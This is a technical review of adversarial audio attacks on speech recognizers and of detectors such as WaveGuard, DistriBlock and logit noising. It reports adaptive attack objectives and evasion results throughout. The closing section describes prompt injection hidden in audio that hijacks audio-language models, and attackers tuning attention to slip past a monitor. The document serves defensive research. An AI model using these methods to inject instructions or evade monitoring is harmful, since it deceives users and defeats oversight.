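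The attack keeps the goal for the cut recording the same length as the text that recording currently gives. If the cut recording gives ten characters partway through the search, the goal for the next step is "this is an", the first ten characters of the target phrase. If the text grows to fourteen characters, so does the goal. The attacker doesn't need to fit half the phrase into half the recording, since the detector only checks that the shorter text agrees with the beginning of the longer one.

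The program can base both losses on the target phrase from the start, because the full transcript will equal that phrase by the end of the search. Although the detector uses the beginning of the current full transcript for its comparison, using that as the goal would be a mistake. Early in the search, the full transcript is still mostly the speaker's own words, so one loss would pull the first half of the recording towards those words while the other pulled it towards the target phrase.

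The program lowered the cap only when the whole recording gave the target phrase and the text of the cut recording exactly matched the beginning of that phrase. To handle random cuts, the program met these conditions for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at the same time. Tramèr and colleagues hoped the result would also work for cuts in between, and it did.

The attack produced the target phrase and fooled the detector every time, even with random cuts. Fooling the detector took little extra noise. Samples in a 16-bit recording can take 65,536 values, and the median of the largest sample change was 41 without the detector and 46 with it, an increase of 12%, or about 1 decibel. Tramèr and colleagues compare this increase to what a simple defence such as rounding the samples achieves.

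A failed adaptive attack doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. The two groups' attacks optimized almost the same sum. Yang and colleagues prepared for up to five cuts, yet a defender who chose cuts at random still had an AUC of 0.734. Tramèr and colleagues prepared for three and left that defender unable to detect the attack. The results differed because of details of the search that a reader of the first paper could not have seen. That reader could have noticed, however, that the AUCs were above 0.5 even when the attacker knew the cut, which suggested that the attack was weak.

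The detector's evaluation was not unusually careless. The designers of nearly all thirteen defences had tried adaptive attacks, yet Tramèr and colleagues got around every defence. They drew general rules for testing from these results.

The detector's basic weakness is that an attacker can optimize a recording to make the two transcripts agree. Like x2 in the two-number example, agreement separates adversarial recordings from ordinary ones only while the attacker ignores it, and it turned out to be easy to control.

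### Two other attacks from 2020

Liu and Ditzler also attacked the detector on DeepSpeech, with 100 Common Voice recordings. They added a term to their sum that makes the network's output depend more on the audio at each moment and less on the backward summary, so that cutting off the end should matter less. They thought this dependence caused the differences the detector looks for, and they left the detector's own comparison out of the sum. For the target phrase "hello google please cancel my medical appointment", DeepSpeech transcribed the first half of their recording as "helo google please cancel m" and the first half of a recording made with the original attack as "strage inlee".

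With the cut at one half, the AUC fell to 0.66 by word error rate and 0.62 by character error rate, which is a large drop but not a complete evasion. The attack also became worse at its main task, as the word error rate between the output and the target phrase rose from 0.13 to 0.21. The noise was louder too. Liu and Ditzler report an average distortion of −30 decibels, against −45 for the original attack, so the peak of the noise was more than five times higher. (The true gap may be smaller, since Yang and colleagues measured −36 decibels for the original attack on the same collection.) The direct method of Tramèr and colleagues did better on all of these measures.

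Zhang, Yan and colleagues took a different approach in *Generating Robust Audio Adversarial Examples with Temporal Dependency*. Their attack, which has no term for the detector, limits the change in each sample to a fixed share of that sample's value, 20% in most of their experiments. The noise is therefore loud where the speech is loud and almost absent in the pauses, and the altered waveform keeps the shape of the original. They expected that preserving this shape would also preserve the consistency that the detector checks.

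Their published transcripts fit that expectation. A recording transcribed in full as "transfer to bob ten dollars" became "transfer to bob" when cut in half, and "please delete the last transaction record" became "please delete the last". By word error rate, the detector's AUC was 0.524 with the cut at one half, barely better than guessing. It was 0.573 at three quarters and 0.575 at four fifths, but 0.770 at two thirds and 0.755 at five sixths, so at those last two cuts the detector could still partly separate attacks from normal speech.

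The attack was also harder to hear. Of 20 volunteers, 65% to 70% noticed nothing abnormal in its recordings, compared with 45% to 60% for Carlini and Wagner's method, although they heard only two recordings of each kind.

It is uncertain how much of the drop in AUC comes from the shape of the noise. Zhang and colleagues attacked Wav2letter+, whose convolutional network computes each output from a limited stretch of audio, but the AUCs of 0.930 and above that they list for comparison are identical to those Yang and colleagues had published for DeepSpeech. A recognizer that doesn't carry a summary back from the end of the recording may give more consistent transcripts after a cut, whatever the attack. Separating the two effects would require comparing the detector's AUCs on both kinds of adversarial example for the same recognizer. Still, the result shows that the detector can fail on a recognizer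 other than DeepSpeech, even against an attack that never computes the detector's score.

### The detector as a baseline in 2026

Researchers still use the detector for comparison. Pizarro and colleagues tested it in 2026 on twelve models of four designs, including Whisper. The test set contained equal numbers of normal and adversarial recordings. Half of the adversarial recordings came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, and half from a variant that hides the noise under louder sounds. Neither attack was designed to evade the detector.

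| Type of recognizer | Versions tested | AUC of the temporal-dependency detector |
|---|---|---|
| CTC model built on wav2vec 2.0 | 3 | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| Encoder-decoder with recurrent layers | 3 | 0.81 to 0.83 |
| Transformer | 3 | 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Whisper | 3 | 0.91 to 0.96 |

On two of the three Whisper versions, the temporal-dependency detector had the highest AUC of the four detectors compared, by 0.01. So the pattern that Yang and colleagues found in DeepSpeech also appears in much newer recognizers, where oblivious attacks still tend to fail when the detector removes part of the recording.

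Pizarro and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack on this detector. They write that all existing detection methods are vulnerable to attackers who include the detector's logic in their search, and they cite Zhang and colleagues as evidence, though the attack by Tramèr and colleagues would have supported the point better. A new detector that beats this baseline without facing adaptive attacks has done better only against attackers who ignore both detectors. The comparison can't show which detector would force an informed attacker to add more noise. For the baseline, the best available estimate of that extra noise is still the 1 decibel measured in 2020.

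In the 2026 test, the detector also failed completely on recordings of only one or two words, and Pizarro and colleagues had to exclude them. Many spoken commands are that short, so a voice-controlled device would need another check for them, even against oblivious attacks.

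## Do detectors that alter the audio and compare transcripts hold up?

The temporal-dependency detector cuts a recording short and checks whether the transcript stays the same. WaveGuard (Hussain et al., USENIX Security 2021) alters the sound of the whole recording instead. It transcribes the recording x and an altered copy g(x), and flags the recording if the character error rate between the two transcripts exceeds a threshold. For DeepSpeech, the thresholds range from 0.32 to 0.48 depending on the alteration g, so up to about a third or a half of the characters can change without an alarm.

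Hussain and colleagues knew that Tramèr and colleagues had defeated the temporal-dependency detector, and they attacked their own detector with full knowledge of how it works. They concluded that three of its five audio alterations are easy to evade, but that evading the other two requires adding clearly audible noise.

### Five ways to alter a recording

Three of the alterations are ordinary signal processing:

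- *Quantization* rounds every sample to one of 64 levels.
- *Down-and-up sampling* reduces the recording from 16,000 to 6,000 samples a second and then fills the gaps by interpolation. This removes everything above 3,000 hertz.
- *Filtering* finds the typical middle frequency of the recording and weakens whatever lies far above or far below it.

*Mel inversion* converts the speech to a mel spectrogram and back into audio. The spectrogram records the strength of each frequency band over time, here using 80 bands spaced to roughly match human hearing. It leaves out the phase, the position of each sound wave in its cycle. A program has to estimate the phase to rebuild the audio, so the new recording sounds similar but has a different waveform.

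*Linear predictive coding* (LPC) also rebuilds the speech, but from a model of the human voice. It treats each sample as a weighted sum of the 20 samples before it, plus a remainder e(n):

x(n) = a₁ · x(n−1) + a₂ · x(n−2) + … + a₂₀ · x(n−20) + e(n)

The weights describe the resonances of the vocal tract, and the remainder represents the sound that enters it from the vocal cords. WaveGuard calculates new weights for each 25-millisecond window and replaces the remainder with random noise.

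Hussain and colleagues expected these last two alterations to be harder to attack because both keep mainly what a listener needs to understand speech. To survive them, the attacker's noise has to change the strength of the mel bands or the resonances that distinguish speech sounds, and such changes are hard to hide.

For mel inversion, this argument is weaker than it looks. DeepSpeech computes its own input features from mel bands, so any noise that fools it must already have changed those bands. Hussain and colleagues anticipated this objection and found that estimating the phase and the missing frequency detail distorts the audio enough to change the recognizer's features. This suggests that much of the protection comes from errors in reconstructing the audio.

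Against oblivious attacks, all five alterations worked well on 100 Common Voice recordings. The AUC was 0.99 or 1.00 for both Carlini and Wagner's attack and an attack by Qin and colleagues that hides the noise under louder sounds. In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed an adversarial recording as "browse to evil dot com". After the recording was quantized, DeepSpeech transcribed it as "i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about", almost exactly what the speaker had said.

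The AUC was lower, between 0.91 and 0.97, for an untargeted attack that adds the same noise to every recording. This attack garbles the original sentence instead of replacing it, so the two transcripts differ less.

### The attack on both transcripts

To evade WaveGuard, the attacker needs a recording that gives the target phrase t both before and after the alteration. Hussain and colleagues therefore minimized

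L(x + δ, t) + L(g(x + δ), t), with the peak of δ no higher than a cap

where L is the CTC loss. The program gave the two losses equal weight and ran for 5,000 steps. Whenever both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly, it lowered the cap by a fifth. For quantization and filtering, the attack used BPDA in its crudest form, which treats the alteration as if it changed nothing. For the other three, Hussain and colleagues wrote smooth approximations and used them in the backward pass only.

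The table gives the peak of the change in steps of the 16-bit scale.

| Alteration | Starting cap | Mean peak of the change | Target phrase from the recording | Target phrase from the altered copy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 81 | 100% | – | – |
| Filtering | 500 | 92 | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantization | 500 | 215 | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Down-and-up sampling | 500 | 342 | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
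| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |

Evading the filtering detector raised the peak of the noise by only about 1 decibel, the same as for the temporal-dependency detector. Evading quantization raised it by about 9 decibels and evading down-and-up sampling by about 13, but the noise still stayed around 33 decibels below the speech or lower.

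Mel inversion and LPC gave way only when the peak of the noise was more than 25 times what it takes to fool DeepSpeech without a detector. At that level the largest change is roughly a sixth of the loudest speech sample, which a listener would certainly hear. (Whether audible noise is protection enough depends on who is listening.)

Making an oblivious attack's noise louder doesn't help it evade detection, because the noise isn't designed to survive the alteration. When Hussain and colleagues scaled such noise up to a peak of 8,000, both detectors still had an AUC of 0.99.

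### What does an AUC of 0.11 mean?

An AUC of 0.11 means that an adversarial recording scores as more suspicious than an ordinary one only about 11% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. The score is this low because rounding to 64 levels changed a few letters in the transcripts of many ordinary recordings, while most adversarial recordings gave exactly the target phrase before and after rounding and so scored zero.

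A reversed detector, which flags recordings whose transcripts agree too well, would work against these particular recordings, with an AUC of 0.89. But it would miss all oblivious attacks, because they produce large disagreements. It would also flag clear, well-recorded speech, because rounding doesn't change the transcript at all.

A detector could avoid the first problem by using two thresholds to reject audio whose transcripts agree too much or too little. It would still have to accept the scores that honest speakers usually get, and the attacker can aim for one of those. This is easier than what the attack already does, because the transcript of the altered copy can then be wrong by a letter or two.

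### How good is the evidence for mel inversion and LPC?

The attack on these two alterations was much better than most attacks that designers make on their own detectors, but the table contains signs that it could have been stronger. With the cap at 500, the recordings made against mel inversion gave the target phrase only 34% of the time before any alteration. An attack on the same recognizer alone succeeds every time with a sixth of that noise. So in about two thirds of cases the search failed to fool the recognizer, which is known to be easy, and the AUC of 0.97 comes largely from attacks that had not fully succeeded against it. Different weights for the two losses might have helped, but Hussain and colleagues kept them equal on the grounds that both losses have the same order of magnitude.

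The search was also stricter than the detector required. It lowered the cap only when both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly, although the threshold for mel inversion was 0.33. The altered copy's transcript could have had seven of the 22 characters in "browse to evil dot com" wrong without triggering the detector. An attack that allowed such errors would probably need less noise.

The quality of the gradient greatly affected the attack on LPC. Hussain and colleagues first used the crude version of BPDA. Even when they raised the cap to 16,000, at which the noise is louder than the speech, the detector identified every recording correctly. As with the temporal-dependency detector, failure with so much noise allowed suggested a weak attack. Instead of accepting the result as proof of robustness, Hussain and colleagues wrote a smooth version of LPC, and with it the attack broke the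 detector at a mean peak of 2,167. The smooth version is itself an approximation, and nobody knows how much a better one would lower that figure.

The gap between the caps of 1,000 and 4,000 is also large. The AUC for LPC was 0.77 at the lower cap and 0.21 at a mean peak of 2,167, so it must have passed 0.5 in between. All the figures come from 100 recordings and one recognizer, DeepSpeech, and the attack ran for 5,000 steps whether it had to satisfy one condition or two.

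The LPC detector may be harder to attack in practice than this result suggests. LPC replaces the remainder with random noise, and the attack used the same noise as the detector, so the attacker knew it exactly. A real detector could draw new noise every time. The attacker would then need EOT, which would make each step slower and perhaps make the attack's final noise louder.

The figures above 2,000 are therefore best read as upper limits on the noise an informed attacker needs. Mel inversion and LPC are probably harder to evade than simple filtering, given how large the gap is. It is much less certain that evading them takes 25 times the noise needed to attack an undefended recognizer.

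### Later tests by other groups

Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, found that WaveGuard can miss attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Loud sounds in speech hide quieter sounds at nearby frequencies. Wu and Rajan either raised the hidden sounds to the edge of audibility or deleted them, without a target phrase or knowledge of how the recognizer works. This changed DeepSpeech's transcript for 84% to 90% of recordings, with an average word error rate of 39% to 44%. WaveGuard detected the altered recordings barely better than guessing would, with an AUC between 0.52 and 0.56.

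Wu and Rajan also tested Carlini and Wagner's attack, on the same recognizer and speech collection that Hussain and colleagues had used. The AUC was 0.67, compared with the 1.00 that Hussain and colleagues had reported. Wu and Rajan don't explain this gap, but the difference in target phrases is a likely cause. Hussain and colleagues had used unrelated sentences such as "hey google". Wu and Rajan used the wrong transcripts that their own attacks had produced, and these were often close to what the speaker said.

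This exposes a limit of the whole approach. The score measures how much the transcript changes, not whether someone has altered the recording. Suppose a speaker says "do not unlock the door" and an attack makes the recognizer output "do unlock the door". Even if the detector's alteration removes the attack's noise and restores the original sentence, the two texts differ by only 4 of 22 characters, or 18%, which is below all five of WaveGuard's thresholds for DeepSpeech. A lower threshold would catch this attack but would also raise more false alarms. An attacker who wants a small but important change to the text may therefore evade the detector without knowing about it.

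Simple alterations still stop some newer attacks. In a test with about ten recordings, the black-box attack on commercial speech services in *ALIF* (2024) succeeded only 38.64% of the time after down-sampling to 12,000 samples a second. Three other defences stopped it. But smoothing each recording with a median filter had little effect on the attack in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024). How well an alteration works seems to depend on where the attack puts its noise, which the defender can't control.

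### Cleaning the audio instead of comparing transcripts

The same alterations can be used in a *cleaner*, which alters every recording and gives the recognizer only the altered copy, without comparing transcripts. Tests of cleaners matter for detectors too, because a comparison of transcripts will usually reveal an attack if cleaning restores the original words. If the words stay wrong after cleaning, the comparison may reveal nothing.

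Even when regenerating the speech reduces errors under attack, it increases errors on unaltered speech. In *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), a network that regenerates the waveform cut the word error rate under one untargeted attack from 113.5% to 41.7%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a recognizer can insert words.) On unaltered speech, the network raised the rate from 12.7% to 17.6%, an increase that a detector avoids.

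In *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested WaveGuard as a cleaner against an attack that alters speech features instead of adding noise to the waveform. The attack converts the speech into the internal features of a speech network, changes them by at most 10% and uses a second network to turn them back into audio. Liao and colleagues computed the changes on Whisper-small without accounting for any defence. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

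With WaveGuard cleaning the audio, Whisper-small's word error rate was 57.0% under this attack and 6.8% on unaltered speech. The strongest conventional attack in the comparison, which, unlike this one, adds noise to the waveform, reached 55.4%, so the new method had almost no advantage. Its advantage was much larger against the defense in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023), which cleans recordings with a diffusion model. The error rate there was 70.9% under the new attack and 42.4% under the conventional one.

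Whisper-small's error rate under the attack was 75.4% without cleaning and 57.0% with it. We can't tell from these figures how often WaveGuard would have raised an alarm. Both transcripts were badly wrong, but a detector would still flag the recording if they were wrong in different ways.

### Neural codecs as cleaners

A codec compresses audio and reconstructs it. Engineers designed conventional codecs such as MP3 and Opus, whereas a *neural codec* learns its compression from data. An encoder network turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, the codec replaces that list with the closest entry in a learned table called a *codebook*, and a decoder network turns the entries back into sound. Each additional codebook encodes what the previous ones missed. Using more codebooks preserves more detail in the speech but may also preserve the attacker's noise.

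*Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) tests three neural codecs placed in front of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacks are untargeted and limit the change to a fixed share of the recording's peak. The first attack does not take the codec into account. The second does, but uses the crude form of BPDA, averaged over eight slightly different copies. The table gives word error rates in per cent, with the change limited to 0.1% of the peak for the first attack and 0.5% for the second. The no-codec results in both columns are for the ordinary attack on the recognizer.

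| Codec | Whisper, codec ignored | Whisper, codec known | wav2vec 2.0, codec ignored | wav2vec 2.0, codec known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 76.8 | 10.1 | 17.4 |
| MP3 | 19.6 | 59.2 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| Opus | 19.2 | 21.9 | 16.7 | 21.9 |
| EnCodec (neural) | 10.5 | 7.1 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| DAC (neural) | 11.1 | 7.0 | 6.3 | 5.7 |
| Mimi (neural) | 8.9 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With the neural codecs, the informed attacker barely raised Whisper's error rate above the 5.3% it has without any attack, probably because the attack was weak rather than because the codecs are excellent defences. The two Whisper columns show that, for all three neural codecs, the attacker who knew the codec and could add five times as much noise did less damage than the one who ignored it. A competent attacker would do at least as much damage, since they could always fall back on the simpler attack. Prescott and colleagues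 checked how far the search had moved towards its goal and found that it had hardly progressed.

The problem is the codebook, which has no usable slope for the same reason as rounding. Suppose a codebook has only two entries, 0 and 1, and the encoder outputs 0.4, so the codec picks 0. The slope of 1 that the crude form of BPDA assumes gives the search no information about where the entries lie. Prescott and colleagues instead replaced the choice of the nearest entry with a weighted average of all entries. The weight of entry e for an encoder output r is proportional to

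exp(−‖r − e‖² / T)

where T is a number that the program lowers from about 1 to 0.1 during the search. In the example, the average is 0.45 when T is 1 and 0.12 when T is 0.1, so it gradually approaches the codec's real answer of 0. At every stage it also changes smoothly with r, which gives the search a usable direction. The final test always uses the real codec.

This attack did substantially more damage than the other two when the codecs used few or a moderate number of codebooks. A moderate number had looked best under the attack that ignored the codec, because it removed much of the noise and kept most of the speech, but that advantage largely disappeared under this attack. Prescott and colleagues don't claim that their attack is the strongest possible, since they used the same schedule for T everywhere. They also didn't test targeted attacks, so it is unclear how much noise an attacker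 would need to get a chosen phrase through a neural codec.

Much as in the WaveGuard study, a crude gradient made a complicated alteration look almost unbreakable, and a gradient that followed the alteration's structure changed the result. Surviving the usual attack is weaker evidence of robustness when an alteration has more steps.

### Attacks that survive compression

Attackers can also use a codec to make the attack. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that listen to audio and answer in text. They tried to make the model's answer contain a chosen string, a goal similar to forcing a target phrase into a transcript. They changed the numbers inside EnCodec, before its codebooks, and used its decoder to turn the result into sound. During the search, they passed the audio through Opus at randomly chosen compression levels.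 They had full access to the model and knew about Opus, but used MP3 and AAC, two other common formats, only in the test.

For comparison, they ran the same search with noise added directly to the waveform, at the same signal-to-noise ratio. These are the success rates on 50 spoken recordings against Qwen2-Audio, over compression levels from 64 to 192 kilobits a second:

| Codec in the test | Known to the attacker | Change made inside EnCodec | Change made to the waveform |
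|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | yes | 80% to 88% | 22% to 26% |
| MP3 | no | 74% to 90% | 22% to 24% |
| AAC | no | 2% | 0% |

Roh and colleagues attribute the difference to frequency. EnCodec's decoder can hardly produce changes above 4,000 hertz, so 88% of the attack's energy fell below that limit, compared with 70% for the waveform attack. Codecs preserve the most detail at those lower frequencies. Training on compressed audio also helped the attack. In a test on music, the same attack without that training never succeeded when Opus compressed the audio to 32 kilobits per second or less.

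The changes were large. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 5.8 decibels, so the speech had less than four times the energy of the noise. Olivier and Raj's untargeted attack on Whisper, which involved no codec, used noise 40 decibels below the speech. Part of the difference may come from EnCodec itself, which changes the waveform even without an attack. Roh and colleagues report that the speech remained highly intelligible.

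They write that their attack bypasses codec-based defences such as WaveGuard by construction, but their main experiments measure whether the chosen string survives compression, not whether a detector flags the audio. The claim is plausible for a detector that compares the model's output before and after Opus or MP3, because the string usually appears both times. It doesn't follow for mel inversion or LPC, and it is clearly wrong for AAC on Qwen2-Audio, where compression removed the string from nearly every answer, so a comparison would have exposed the attack. That protection may not last, because an attacker who expected AAC could include it in the search. On another model, Qwen2.5-Omni, 54% to 66% of the attacks on spoken banking requests survived AAC even though the search hadn't included it.

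## Can signals from inside the model give an attack away?

A transcript leaves out most of what a recognizer computes, including the probabilities it assigns to possible letters. Two recordings can therefore produce the same transcript even if the chosen letters were far more probable than the alternatives in one and only slightly more probable in the other. Some detectors look for this difference, either in the probabilities or in the computations that produce them.

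### Measuring uncertainty with entropy

The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*. If the recognizer gives n symbols the probabilities p₁ to pₙ at one time step, the entropy of that step is

H = −(p₁ · log p₁ + p₂ · log p₂ + … + pₙ · log pₙ)

The entropy H is zero when one symbol has all the probability, and its maximum is log n, when all n symbols are equally likely. The *mean entropy* of a recording is the average of H over all its time steps.

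This example uses a recognizer with three symbols, "a", "b" and the blank, and two recordings of four frames each. Probabilities are listed in the same order as the symbols, and logarithms are natural.

| Frame | Recording A | Entropy | Recording B | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 |
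| 4 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Mean | | 0.31 | | 0.80 |

A decoder that picks the most likely symbol in each frame outputs "ab" for both recordings. The recognizer is uncertain only once in recording A, at the transition from one sound to the next, but it is uncertain throughout recording B, where the mean entropy is more than twice as high. The maximum entropy is higher for A (0.90) than for B (0.80), so which recording scores higher depends on how a detector combines the frames into one score.

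Adversarial recordings tend to look like recording B. The attack is penalized for all the noise it adds and can stop once the recognizer outputs the target phrase, so the letters of that phrase often score only slightly higher than the alternatives. The speaker's own words are also still in the audio, and they raise the scores of other letters.

This is only a tendency. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that an attack that raises the probability of its target also lowers the entropy, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If the attacker kept altering recording B until the most likely symbol had a probability of 0.98 in every frame, the mean entropy would fall to 0.11, well below that of the honest recording.

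### A first test on spoken digits

Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested entropy as a sign of attack on a small recognizer for sequences of digits. They scored each recording by the highest entropy across its time steps, fitted a bell curve to the scores of 1,000 benign recordings, and flagged any recording whose score was improbable under that curve. The detector therefore needed no examples of attacks.

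They compared an ordinary network with three designs that average the outputs of several networks to estimate uncertainty better. On 1,000 benign and 1,000 adversarial recordings, the AUC of the entropy score was between 0.978 and 0.998 for all four designs and both noise levels tested. The ordinary network did about as well as the others, with AUCs of 0.989 and 0.997. Scores based on disagreement among the averaged networks were erratic. The AUC of one of them, mutual information, ranged from 0.41 to 0.99.

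All the attacks were oblivious to the detector. For all four designs, the detector did slightly better against the quieter attacks, perhaps because less noise makes it harder for an attacker to make the recognizer certain. But the quieter attacks also failed more often, and on the three averaging designs even the louder ones got only 40% to 70% of the target digits right. An attack that partly fails probably leaves the recognizer very uncertain, which makes it easy to catch but not very dangerous.

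### DistriBlock

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, which appeared at a conference in 2024, applied the idea to seven full-size recognizers for English, German, Italian and Mandarin. At each time step, DistriBlock computes six numbers from the output probabilities:

- the entropy
- the largest, the smallest and the median probability
- two measures of how much the probabilities change from this step to the next (the Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergences).

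It summarizes each of the six over time by its mean, median, minimum and maximum, which gives 24 scores per recording. The simplest detector fits a bell curve to one of these scores, as in the digit study. Another combines the votes of three to nine such detectors. The third is a small neural network that takes all the features as input and is trained on 80 adversarial and 80 benign recordings.

Pizarro and colleagues were surprised that the best single score was the median probability averaged over time. A possible explanation is that, in a vocabulary of thousands of word fragments, the median fragment makes no sense at that point in the sentence, and its probability rises when the recognizer assigns less probability to its first choice. Mean entropy did almost as well.

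With the averaged median, DistriBlock's AUC against Carlini and Wagner's attack ranged from 0.95 to 1.00 and averaged 0.99. The temporal-dependency detector averaged 0.95 on the same recordings. When the benign recordings contained background noise, DistriBlock's average fell to 0.97. The detector based on the small network needed only about 20 milliseconds more per recording.

The results are less impressive at a fixed threshold. Thresholds were chosen to flag at most 1% of benign recordings where possible. The bell-curve detector then classified 91.6% of recordings correctly when given equal numbers of benign and adversarial ones, which implies it missed about one attack in six. It missed more than a third of the attacks on the English recognizer with a language model. Each test used only 100 benign recordings, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm.

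Untargeted attacks were harder to detect. The average AUC was 0.60 against one that changes samples by trial and error and garbles a fifth to two fifths of the words. With thresholds set to catch at least half of the untargeted attacks, the bell-curve detector flagged 49% of benign recordings on average.

### What happened when its designers attacked it

Pizarro and colleagues then attacked DistriBlock with full knowledge of it, by minimizing

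(1 − α) · [the usual sum] + α · |s(x + δ) − s̄|

where s is the recording's score, s̄ is the average score of benign recordings and α is 0.3. A bell-curve detector flags scores that are too low as well as too high, so the attacker aims for the middle, although any score inside the accepted range would pass.

They started from 100 recordings that already produced the target phrase and ran 1,000 more steps. In the main version, the cap on the noise stayed fixed for the first 500 steps and then began to fall. In a variant in the appendix, the extra term covered two scores, the averaged median and the averaged Kullback-Leibler divergence. Noise peaks are given in decibels below the peak of the speech, so a higher number means quieter noise.

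| Recognizer | Oblivious: noise | AUC | Main adaptive attack: noise | AUC | Two-score variant: noise | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, Italian | 45 | 1.00 | 18 | 0.34 | 39 | 0.80 |
| LSTM, English | 33 | 1.00 | 14 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.85 |
| LSTM, English, with language model | 36 | 0.95 | 17 | 0.43 | 35 | 0.87 |
| wav2vec 2.0, Mandarin | 31 | 0.99 | 4 | 0.38 | 30 | 0.52 |
| wav2vec 2.0, German | 51 | 1.00 | 11 | 0.26 | 42 | 0.44 |
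| Transformer, Mandarin | 49 | 0.99 | 8 | 0.29 | 36 | 0.53 |
| Transformer, English | 54 | 1.00 | 15 | 0.25 | 40 | 0.76 |

The main attack defeated the detector on every recognizer. It pulled the scores so close to the benign average that the adversarial recordings looked more typical than real ones. But the noise was loud, with a peak between an eighth and almost two thirds of the loudest speech sample. Pizarro and colleagues concluded that recordings that evade DistriBlock are much noisier and therefore easier to notice.

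The last two columns don't fit that conclusion. On three of the seven recognizers, the two-score variant made the detector no better than chance, with noise about as quiet as in Carlini and Wagner's original attack on DeepSpeech, or quieter. Another variant, which raised α after each success, brought the AUC to 0.47 on the Italian recognizer, with noise 27 decibels below the speech, and to 0.53 on the English LSTM without a language model, with noise 24 decibels below. An attacker can try every variant and keep the one that works best on the target recognizer. The loud noise in the main attack is therefore partly due to its search method. Only the English transformer and the English LSTM with a language model withstood all the quieter variants reasonably well. In 2026 Pizarro and colleagues attacked DistriBlock again, and its AUC fell to about 0.7 on three versions of a German recognizer.

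The 2023 study also proposes a fallback for the loud recordings. It removes frequencies above 7,000 hertz, applies a noise-reduction program and compares the transcripts from before and after these changes. For recordings made to evade the bell-curve detector, this raised accuracy from 45% to 92%. But the fallback compares transcripts, as WaveGuard does, and the attack was not designed to evade that comparison.

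### Adding noise to the scores

Park, Ji and Kim (2021), in *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples with Logit Noising*, test the recognizer's certainty indirectly. A network computes a raw score for each symbol, called a *logit*, before it outputs probabilities. In DeepSpeech, they found that the gap between the two highest logits clustered around 4 to 6 for adversarial recordings but was often larger for benign ones, up to about 10. Their detector adds random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every logit, decodes the result and compares it with the normal transcript. It does this four times and raises an alarm if the average character error rate is above 60%.

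This works because such noise reverses small gaps between logits far more often than large ones. When two logits each receive it, the noise in their difference has a standard deviation of 3 · √2, or about 4.2. A gap of 5 then reverses about 12% of the time, and a gap of 10 less than 1% of the time. At 50 frames a second, that is about six wrong symbols per second for the smaller gap and one every two seconds for the larger, counting only the second-highest logit as a possible replacement.

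The detector made no errors on 500 recordings from Carlini and Wagner's attack and 500 benign ones. It missed 1.4% of 500 recordings from attacks designed to survive being played through a loudspeaker, and flagged 0.6% of the benign ones. The temporal-dependency detector missed more than half of those attacks.

Park and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They predict that one would be difficult because producing the phrase while also controlling the gaps between logits would take a lot of computation. This isn't a strong argument, because the gaps have a usable gradient and the attacker could add a penalty for every gap below 10. Computing time has also rarely stopped an attacker who can work offline. It is unknown how much more noise the wider gaps would require.

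### Watching attention in audio-language models

Newer models take spoken instructions and answer or act on them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied attacks in which a third party alters a recording that a user gives to such a model. For example, the user asks for a transcript of a meeting, but the model instead follows an instruction hidden in the audio.

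Low confidence is a poor warning sign of an attack. When Chen and colleagues masked part of the audio and measured how far the model's output scores moved, the AUC was between 0.71 and 0.85. They attribute the weak result to models being overconfident about the altered audio. Using the same kind of score instead of the character error rate with WaveGuard's alterations gave AUCs below 0.6. *SoundBreak* (2026) describes a similar problem in models that answer questions about video with sound. One attack that changed only the audio succeeded 96% of the time, yet the models' average confidence fell only from 0.93 to 0.85. *SoundBreak* concludes that such attacks would be hard to detect by monitoring uncertainty, though a drop of that size could still be useful if confidence varied little from one answer to the next.

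The check that worked best used *attention weights* from further inside the model. These weights determine how much each generated word draws on each part of the input. For every layer, Chen and colleagues subtracted the attention on the user's request from the attention on the supplied audio. They compressed the resulting differences and trained a linear classifier on them to separate normal from altered recordings. Its *precision*, the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.98, and its *recall*, the share of attacks it caught, was 0.93.

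Chen and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows that the defender watches attention and therefore manipulates it less strongly. The detector's precision fell to 0.90 and its recall to 0.69, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 0.10. They describe a trade-off in which drawing more attention to the altered audio makes an attack more reliable but easier to detect.

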